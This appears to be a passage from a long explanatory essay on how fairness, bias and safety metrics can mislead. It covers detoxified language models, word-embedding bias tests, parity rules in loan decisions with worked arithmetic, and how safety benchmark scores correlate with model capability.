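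The human evidence also has limits. Raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they had trouble with sarcasm, quotations and neutral reports of crime. Only three texts from the model with all three interventions scored in the top band. So the human ratings confirm the large reductions, but they can't show whether going from 2% to 1% made any difference to a reader.

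### What the models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured how detoxification affected the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token of real text. The strictest data filter raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size. Part of this increase was intended, because a detoxified model should be bad at predicting abuse. The loss rose most on toxic documents, by 34%, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones.

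The increase in loss was uneven across groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, more for women than for men. Among the four ethnic categories, the unaltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

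Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. The unaltered model already predicted tweets in African American English much less well than tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77). With tweets as openings, Perspective's probability of toxicity after filtering was 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. But human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each dialect, found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. They also found that filtering had reduced toxicity after African American English openings from 0.11 to 0.02, so speakers of the dialect would have benefited in that respect despite the wider gap in prediction.

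Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined the loss more closely. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and tested it on pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning in African American English and White-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which re-expresses the loss as the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. GeDi, which uses a smaller model to correct the main one, greatly widened the gap between the dialects at stronger settings. The unaltered model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting shown it was almost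 400 times as high.

That last figure overstates what a user would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a method nearly forbids certain words. Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the altered and original models. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three people judged each comparison. All four methods reduced toxicity but made the writing worse, more so after prompts in African American English. Every altered model was more likely than the original to go off topic when continuing the African American English tweets, and workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often after these tweets as after White-aligned ones.

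Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Real abuse often targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in toxic comments more often than their meaning warrants. A classifier learns both associations, and a detoxified model then avoids the dialect and these words as well as the insults.

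Welbl and colleagues found much the same with a different model and partly different methods, which makes the result fairly convincing for that generation of models. Neither team observed users. Xu and colleagues argue that people would have to change how they write to get good service, and that this is demeaning. This harm is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Nobody measured how much distress the removed insults would have caused, either.

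We can't assume these effects are the same size in current chatbots, which are much bigger and get further training to follow instructions. Newer work on detoxification doesn't necessarily help, because it may still use old models. *UniDetox* (2025), for instance, ranks methods on GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and LLaMA2. But the cause that Xu and colleagues identified does not depend on a model's size, and it will apply wherever a developer filters training text with a classifier that has the same faults.

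### The end of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. When the same tool is used for both, the evaluation can't detect the tool's filtering mistakes. If the tool wrongly removes harmless text in a dialect from the training data, the model writes less in that dialect, and the tool then scores the model better. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by using a separate classifier to filter their model's output. The filtered output still scored very well on Perspective, so using the same tool twice can't explain the whole improvement, although the classifier was trained on comments from a similar dataset.

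Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore the same openings in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic openings. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Researchers who scored a new method with the later version but copied other methods' results from older papers could have reported an improvement that came only from the change in Perspective.

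This problem is about to become permanent. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will stop the service after 31 December 2026 because there is less demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another. After that, researchers will be unable to recheck old results or place new models on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which at least gives later tools a basis for comparison.

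Hartmann and colleagues found no replacement for Jigsaw's Perspective that has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Models such as Llama Guard judge a text against a written policy, so the definition of harm depends on whoever writes the policy. They also make the fair point that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published much more about it than competitors did about their own tools.

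### What papers on "bias" say is harmful

"Bias" often goes undefined in research on language models, while toxicity at least has a definition that people can dispute. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology, all they could find from before May 2020. They sorted each paper both by the harm that motivated it and by what its technique measured or tried to reduce. They distinguished allocational harms, where a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out.

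| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of jobs, credit and the like | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes about a group | 50 | 58 |
| Other harm through portrayal or poorer service | 52 | 43 |
| Suspect links between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in several rows, and 20 surveys and frameworks form a separate category. In the first row, about a fifth of the papers cited harms such as unfair hiring as motivation, but only four papers had a technique that measured or reduced such harms. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern and often treated bias as a matter of accuracy. Blodgett and colleagues found that even papers with a clear motivation often failed to explain what was harmful, to whom and why.

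These figures describe the field as it was in 2020, and they don't show that the other papers measured nothing of value. Blodgett and colleagues insist that a stereotype is a harm in itself, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it. This argument supports papers about text that people read. It gives less support to the 54 papers on embeddings, the largest group in the review, because users never see embeddings and can be harmed only through another program that uses them.

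### A test of word associations

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program derives these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, we can compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

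The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, uses these cosines to look for stereotypes. The researcher picks two sets of target words, such as male and female words, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. For each target word w, the association is

s(w) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

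Here is an invented example with two male and two female words:

| Word | Career | Family | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| man | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| she | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| woman | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The male words average 0.15 and the female words −0.15, a difference of 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four associations, about 0.16, gives an effect size of 1.9. An effect size of 0 would mean no difference, and the maximum is 2 when the sets are of equal size.

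Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that text carries associations like those psychologists measure in people. Others later took WEAT scores as a sign of whether a program built on the embeddings would treat people unfairly. They could then call a "debiasing" method successful if it lowered the score.

### Whether the association score predicts anything

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in word embeddings matches bias in the programs that use them. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They trained English and Spanish embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart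 after training. Each time, they recalculated WEAT, used the embeddings in a working program and measured the parity gap, which is the difference in the program's error rates between groups.

One program did coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may link "she" to the nurse. The other program detected hate speech, and the researchers compared how well it worked on tweets aimed at different groups.

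Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no general correlation between WEAT scores and gaps in task performance. The best case was coreference, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the parity gap using word2vec but none using fastText. For English hate speech, one way of changing the embeddings produced a moderate positive correlation with the gap in missed cases and the other a moderate negative one, so the two cancelled out. In some conditions, then, a debiasing method that improved the WEAT score would have come with a worse gap. The researchers conclude that WEAT is still good for describing human texts but that nobody should use it to measure progress in debiasing.

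A partial explanation is that WEAT's words for careers and families are not necessarily the words that matter in the program. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the program's test. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) had already shown that the correlation can depend on the dataset. A different bias score correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but when they calculated the score on another dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation (r² = 0.025).

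The original result therefore understated how well association scores can predict bias in a task, which they can do if they cover the same words and the same bias as the task. It was about right for how people were using the scores. There is much less evidence that a general-purpose score, calculated once, can predict bias in every use.

### Trick tests and bedtime stories

Large language models have since replaced static word embeddings, and in a typical bias benchmark, a model now completes or answers a short, contrived sentence. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) called these benchmarks "trick tests" and compared them with tests based on longer writing that someone might really request. The only bias they studied was the association of occupations with men or women.

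For one trick test in the 2024 version of their study, Lum and colleagues gave each model an occupation followed by "is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. For another, they asked whom a pronoun referred to. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user with that job, and a short exercise for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted pronouns to decide whether a text was about a man or a woman.

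Three metrics measure gender bias in a model's stories about people in different jobs. Neutrality is the average gap between the shares of stories about women and about men, skew is the average lean towards men, and stereotype is the average lean towards whichever sex is more common in the job. If 90% of a model's stories about nurses are about women and 90% of its stories about plumbers are about men, the gap for each job is 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1). Neutrality and stereotype are both 0.8, but skew is 0 because the two leans cancel, so a developer who reported only skew could call this model unbiased.

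Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every trick test. Across the three metrics and three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from picking a model at random. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so even a good test of bias in bedtime stories reveals little about bias in language exercises. The paper's 2025 version reports no significant correlation between the standard metrics and the metrics for longer texts.

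The 2024 version tested only seven models, all of them now old. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. They also wrote the prompts themselves instead of taking them from real requests, and no child heard any of the stories. Still, the burden of proof is on a benchmark's users to show that it predicts something, and this study found no evidence to support them.

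### Results from newer models

Research since 2025 has not settled whether bias in a language model carries over to the tasks it is used for. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed, with weak links in fine-tuned models and stronger ones in models that were only given instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that many studies found no link because they used different metrics for the model and the task. It used the same metric for both and found that bias in the original model can carry over.

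*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that a model's associations between groups and social status do not reliably predict biased decisions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) offers a reason why tests on contrived text may mislead. It studied simple classifiers used to detect signs of bias in a model's internal state. The classifiers had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on contrived sentence pairs (0.5 is guessing), but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, because the signal there is much fainter.

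*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), the most recent test, ran ten audit tools on the same ten frontier models. The tools found bias but ranked the models differently. All ten examine what models write, not their internal workings, so moving from embeddings to outputs did not remove the disagreement. A buyer could reasonably conclude from such audits that a model has some bias, but should be much more careful about concluding that it has less bias than a competitor.

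### When equal treatment is the mistake

Many of these tests assume that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this assumption is wrong in some settings. US law makes men but not women subject to a draft, so a model that gives the same answer about both is mistaken. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because the insult draws on a stereotype about Muslims, and a moderation system that ignores the stereotype will misjudge the harm.

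Researchers built a benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and tested ten models on it. They found that awareness of relevant differences is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing debiasing methods can reduce this awareness. A debiasing method could therefore improve a model's score on a test of equal treatment while making its answers less accurate or less considerate.

The argument is strongest for questions of fact, like the one about the draft. Whether one insult is worse than another is a question of values, and anyone building a benchmark has to adopt somebody's answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and separate fact-based from value-based questions, so that a reader who disagrees with the values can still use the fact-based ones.

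### Scores as an early warning

Defenders of these metrics can reply that a score may still be useful even if it correlates weakly with one task. Welbl and colleagues themselves say automatic scoring gives a "first, low-cost indication" of toxicity, and a first indication can save work without being very accurate.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models would treat women unfairly in a hiring tool, and that an easily computed score flags 30 of the models, including 6 of the 10. A developer who tests the 30 flagged models will find 6 unfair ones, twice the average from testing 30 at random, even though the correlation between being flagged and being unfair is only about 0.22.

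It has also missed 4 models, which are among the 70 that got a clean result. An early warning justifies a closer look at the models it flags, but it doesn't justify calling the rest "fair". In the 2024 reanalysis of WEAT, for example, embeddings with a score of exactly zero were still associated with a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference program's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The defence also needs evidence that the score does better than chance for the use in question. The reanalysis found such evidence for coreference but not for hate speech, and Lum and colleagues found none for bedtime stories. Without it, a developer cannot know whether the 30 flagged models are worth testing first.

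A high score may be a useful symptom before developers train or filter with the score. Afterwards, the method has removed whatever the score could detect, and the score's errors make up a larger share of what remains, as the advertisement for bassoon lessons shows. A paper that reports a reduced score as its result therefore needs a separate measure to show that the problem itself got smaller. For this, Welbl and colleagues paid people to read 300 continuations from each version of the model, and many of the readers said that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

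## Fair classifiers: parity gaps and the people they are meant to help

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Researchers define fairness in classifiers more precisely than bias in language models, which may help explain why almost half of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concern fairness. Classifiers often feed directly into decisions about people, so a method that closes a parity gap can change who gets a loan. Whether this helps those people depends on how the loan affects them.

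### Parity in approvals and parity in errors

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and that more people in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 32 (80%) | 56 (80%) |
| Applicants who would default | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among those who would default | 12 (20%) | 6 (20%) |
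| All approvals | 44 (44%) | 62 (62%) |

Let D = 1 mean that the bank approves an applicant, and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

This bank misses it by 18 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and also among those who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

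P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

The bank meets both conditions, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Many papers require only equal true positive rates, a weaker condition called equal opportunity.

The bank can't meet both definitions at once. A group's approval rate equals the false positive rate plus the share who would repay times the difference between the two rates. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in approvals is therefore

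(0.7 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

One definition of fairness requires a bank to approve two groups of applicants at the same overall rate. Another requires it to approve future repayers at the same rate in both groups, and future defaulters at the same rate in both groups. A bank can meet both definitions only if the groups repay equally often, or if it approves future defaulters as readily as future repayers. A paper that calls a method "fair" uses one of these definitions, and the method may well fail the other.

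### Training and reporting

An ordinary classifier learns to make as few costly errors as possible on past cases. A fair one usually learns to reduce a weighted sum, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write roughly as

(1 − λ) × the decision-maker's loss + λ × unfairness

The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the loss counts, to 1, where only unfairness counts. Other methods change the data before training or adjust a trained classifier's decisions, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group.

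The researchers then test the result on a standard dataset. They might report that the parity gap fell from 18 points to 3 while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023), most of the field defines fairness this way, as reducing the gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Neither number shows whose decisions changed. The gap could have narrowed because group A gained 15 approvals or because group B lost 15.

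### The standard datasets

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets from fairness research and found that the three most popular were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort et al.) reviewed 341 papers on reducing bias in classifiers, and Adult was again the most common dataset.

Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. No bank or employer makes that prediction, so nobody gains or loses when the classifier is wrong. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers from the 1970s. One of its codes covers both single men and women who had married, so researchers cannot reliably recover the borrowers' sex, yet papers have used the dataset to report gaps between men and women. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao and colleagues argue that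 the COMPAS data contain measurement errors and that researchers who treat them as a general-purpose benchmark overlook the court setting they came from.

Shared datasets let researchers compare algorithms under equal conditions, as a shared nudity detector does for image generators. A smaller parity gap on the Adult dataset is evidence about an algorithm, but it would take a further argument to conclude anything from it about a group of people.

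### Gaps that come from chance or from the metric

Some of the unfairness that papers report may be noise. Cooper and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), trained the same kind of classifier many times on random resamples of the same data and compared the predictions. For some people, the classifiers disagreed so much that the decision was in effect arbitrary. The researchers then combined many classifiers and withheld a prediction where they disagreed too much. On most of the standard benchmarks, the results were close to fair without any fairness method. A team that trains its classifier only once could therefore credit its fairness method with an improvement that was due to chance. Someone still has to decide the cases where the prediction is withheld.

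*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) applies a related idea to audits, weighing how reliable a gap is before recommending action. Only 8 of its real-world audits (21.1%) still warranted immediate mitigation once statistical evidence was taken into account. The approach mostly postpones action until there is more evidence. This avoids needless corrections, but a serious injustice to a small group could continue for years before the evidence was conclusive. In a group of 40 people, for example, a measured approval rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

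The metric may also be faulty. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their tests of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest items such as jobs or scientific papers. Some metrics cannot always be computed because they can involve dividing by zero. Others can produce only part of their nominal range. On a scale from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair), a score of 0.5 looks middling, but it is a bad result if the metric can only produce values from 0.3 to 0.6. Some metrics stay close to 0 however unfair the recommendations are. Rampisela and colleagues also found that a metric of fairness between groups cannot replace one of fairness between individuals.

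Parity gaps in classifiers are simpler, and a difference between two approval rates always lies between 0 and 100 points. But if nobody in a small group repays, the group has no true positive rate, so equal opportunity is undefined for it.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Even a well-measured parity gap covers only the moment of decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model what happens to loan applicants afterwards. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off, and borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The researchers calculate the average change in each group's scores when the bank maximizes profit with no fairness constraint, subject to demographic parity, and subject to equal opportunity.

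In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is zero when p = 150/225, or two-thirds. A loan to someone less likely to repay than that will lower their score on average.

Suppose a profit-seeking bank lends to the 20 safest of 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group, and 90% of them repay. The 18 who repay gain 1,350 points in total and the 2 who default lose 300, so the group gains 1,050. If the bank lends to half the applicants in the other group, a parity rule requires it to lend to half of this group too, so it must add 30 riskier borrowers. If only 40% of them repay, 12 people gain a total of 900 points and 18 lose a total of 2,700. The group loses 1,800 points on the extra loans and ends up 750 points below where it started.

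The result depends heavily on how many of the extra borrowers repay:

| Repayment rate among the 30 extra borrowers | Change from the extra loans | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1,800 | −750 |
| 60% | −450 | +600 |
| 70% | +225 | +1,275 |
| 80% | +900 | +1,950 |

Liu and colleagues call the outcome at 40% active harm, because the group's average score falls. At 60% they would call it relative harm, because the group still gains, but less than the 1,050 points it would have gained from the profit-seeking bank. At 70% and 80%, parity helps the group. These are group totals, and even at 40%, 12 people got a loan, repaid it and ended up better off because of the rule.

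A bank may turn away people who repay 70% of the time because a default costs it much more than a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times as much, the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%, and if it costs ten times as much, at about 91%. People with repayment rates between two-thirds and the bank's break-even point are too risky for the bank, although a loan would on average raise their scores. A parity rule helps when most of the extra loans go to these people, but it does harm when it leads the bank to lend to people whose repayment rates are well below two-thirds.

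Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity left that group about as well off as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the policies caused active harm, because the bank was so cautious with everyone that matching the white group's rate required fewer risky loans.

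Their proofs cover more cases, and neither definition is better in all of them. Demographic parity is more likely to overshoot when the disadvantaged group is small, since the bank then loses less by lending too much to that group than by cutting profitable loans to the majority. Equal opportunity can also overshoot, or it can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Both rules are more likely to help if the scores underestimate how well the disadvantaged group repays. This matters in practice, since people often want a parity rule because they distrust the scores.

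Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but simulated the consequences of lending, choosing score changes of 75 and 150 points as a simple model. They followed one round of lending and did not observe any bank that had adopted a parity rule. Their study proves that parity does not guarantee a benefit, but we can't learn from it how often parity rules have harmed anyone.

### If refusal also does damage

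Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average, though they note that a refused credit inquiry may lower it slightly compared with a default. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of credit data but assumed in several of their simulations that a refusal lowers the score by 50 points. Under that assumption, the 30 riskier applicants in the worked example would lose 1,500 points in total if refused. If parity led the lender to approve them and 40% repaid, they would lose 1,800 points, 300 more than if refused. If 60% repaid, they would lose 450 points, 1,050 fewer than if refused. The break-even repayment rate falls from two-thirds to about 44%.

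A fifty-point drop after a loan refusal is probably too large if the score is only a credit score. It is more reasonable if the score represents someone's overall financial position and the loan would have paid for training or a car to get to work.

Valdrighi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a fairer lending policy could also be better for the lender. In their simulation, applicants return after the policy's earlier decisions have changed their scores, and those who repaid a first loan are then safer customers. When repayment added 75 points to a score, for every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19 there was a fairer one that was better for the lender, the applicants or both, and worse for neither. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants had not changed.

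This result holds for a rule that helps the worse-off group without raising refusals in the other. When the researchers tried a rule that only shrinks the gap between the groups, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The lender lost more on white applicants than it gained on the others, and did best with no weight on fairness.

In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that applicants' scores stay the same when they repay or are refused, and fall by 150 points when they default. A somewhat fairer policy then approved more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. When they applied again, the policy correctly refused more of them, so its measured accuracy improved. A bank comparing the two policies would then find the fairer one more accurate and no worse on its fairness metric, although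 it had left Black applicants less able to repay. The assumptions are deliberately extreme, but they show how a bank that relies on accuracy and parity alone could miss this harm.

### Levelling down

A method can also close a gap by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call both "levelling down". One example is the bank that reached an acceptable approval ratio by cutting loan approvals for the advantaged group from 60% to 37.5%. Similarly, if a test detects a disease in 90% of the patients who have it in one group and 70% in another, a hospital could achieve parity by missing 20 more patients per 100 in the first group, which would help nobody in the second.

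McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, show this happening with real records. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to build a model that predicts which students will not finish their programmes, and applied six published fairness methods to its predictions. One method flips selected predictions to reduce a gap while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. The table gives the results for women and men before and after flipping.

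| | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students: predicted to succeed | 87.8% → 96.3% | 77.0% → 91.4% | 10.8 → 4.9 |
| Successful students: predicted to succeed | 96.6% → 99.8% | 93.1% → 99.5% | 3.5 → 0.3 |
| Unsuccessful students: predicted to succeed | 56.1% → 83.7% | 40.6% → 73.4% | 15.5 → 10.3 |

The method narrowed every gap between women and men, so it improved on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But advisers' lists leave out students whom the model predicts will succeed, and the share of struggling students who would go unnoticed rose by more than 25 percentage points for both sexes. The method also spared some successful students a needless and possibly stigmatising flag, but this benefit is small in a system meant to find students in trouble.

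Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell conclude that researchers on fair machine learning do not measure or report enough to justify levelling down when it occurs. They propose "levelling up" instead, which requires a classifier to reach a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of the patients who have the disease. The hospital could not meet that minimum by missing more of these patients.

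The objection that worsening one group's results benefits no one is strongest where a good result for one person makes nobody else worse off, as with a diagnosis. It is weaker for jobs or university places. If an employer filling ten vacancies hires fewer people from one group, it hires more from another. People can still object to this, but on other grounds, because it benefits the people hired instead.

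### Parity for its own sake

Supporters of parity can accept all these calculations and still want the rule if they think inequality between groups is unjust because of how it arose. If group A repays less often because banks and employers shut its members out in the past, a bank that refuses them loans for that reason extends the injustice, even if each refusal protects an applicant's credit score. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality, and that their analysis takes both as given.

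The law may also require parity, or a good reason for departing from it, regardless of how a loan later affects the borrower. But many methods reach parity by using a different cut-off for each group, and both lending studies warn that this may itself be open to legal challenge.

A credit score is a rather narrow proxy for how well a borrower is doing, and it leaves out the value of the loan itself. Someone who borrows to pay for an operation and then defaults has a worse score but may still be glad of the money. A policy that keeps such people from borrowing "for their own good" also takes away a decision that other people get to make for themselves. But a default can bring debt collectors as well as a lower score, so the 150-point drop may understate the damage as easily as overstate it.

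Giving 30 people loans that 18 of them cannot repay is still a bad idea, but the repayment rate depends partly on the size of the loan, the interest and what happens after a missed payment. If gentler terms raised repayment from 40% to 70%, the same 30 loans would add 225 points instead of removing 1,800, and the bank would satisfy the parity rule without harming the group. The parity metric would be the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's expected improvement, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. To do this, a bank would first have to gather enough evidence to predict reliably how loans affect people.

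### Fairness methods in working institutions

Many institutions that might use these methods have little control over their classifiers. According to McConvey and colleagues, colleges usually buy early-warning systems from vendors and cannot see how the models work or retrain them, so they can adjust only the outputs. The researchers worked under the same restriction, but they did not test a live system, and their results come from a single college.

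Under these conditions, some of the methods went wrong in ways that a benchmark paper would probably not reveal. Two of the six, as McConvey and colleagues implemented them, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. That group was international students, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. Both methods therefore shifted the predictions further in the international students' favour and widened the gap. With one method, the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. This left the missed students worse off, because no adviser would contact a student who was predicted to succeed. When the researchers had the other method choose the disadvantaged group by its actual results, the gap narrowed.

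A different method came close to demographic parity between domestic and international students by aiming to predict success for half of each group. It missed far fewer struggling students, 16% of domestic and 9% of international ones, but it did so by flagging more than half of all students, when the college's advisers could plausibly handle between 8% and 25%. Most flagged students would have received no help, or the advisers would have needed another way to choose among them, which would also have to be checked for fairness.

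McConvey and colleagues had to drop a seventh method. It was defined for exactly two groups, but the college recorded four age categories and three gender categories. Even for comparing domestic and international students, which involves only two groups, they estimated that the method would take months to run.

They use the term "fairness theatre" for a dashboard on which the groups' metrics converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not suggest that anyone intends to deceive. A college that can adjust only the outputs will naturally judge its efforts by metrics calculated from those outputs.

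The study compares predictions with what students had already done, so it can't show whether any of the methods would have kept more of them enrolled. McConvey and colleagues also cite earlier work that found limited evidence that the help these systems trigger reduces dropout. As with the health-care model that predicted cost instead of need, the larger problem may be what the model is built to predict, since an adviser can't help every student who is likely to leave.

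## Safety benchmarks for language models: capability, scorers and rankings

A language model's safety score depends on a scorer, which classifies the model's answers as safe or unsafe. The scorer is usually another language model with written instructions and a threshold. This leaves more to judgement than the parity gap in a bank's loan decisions, which anyone can calculate from a fixed formula. A safety score can improve because a safety method worked, because the model became more capable in general, or because the researchers used a more lenient scorer.

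### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmark scores with a single measure of capability across 26 chat models to find out which benchmarks would let a developer pass off a larger model's higher scores as progress in safety.

They began with each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. The scores they list run from −7.56 for a very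 small version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

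### Which safety scores rise with capability

The table shows a selection of the correlations. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
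| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
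| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hardly distinct from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely correlated with capability.

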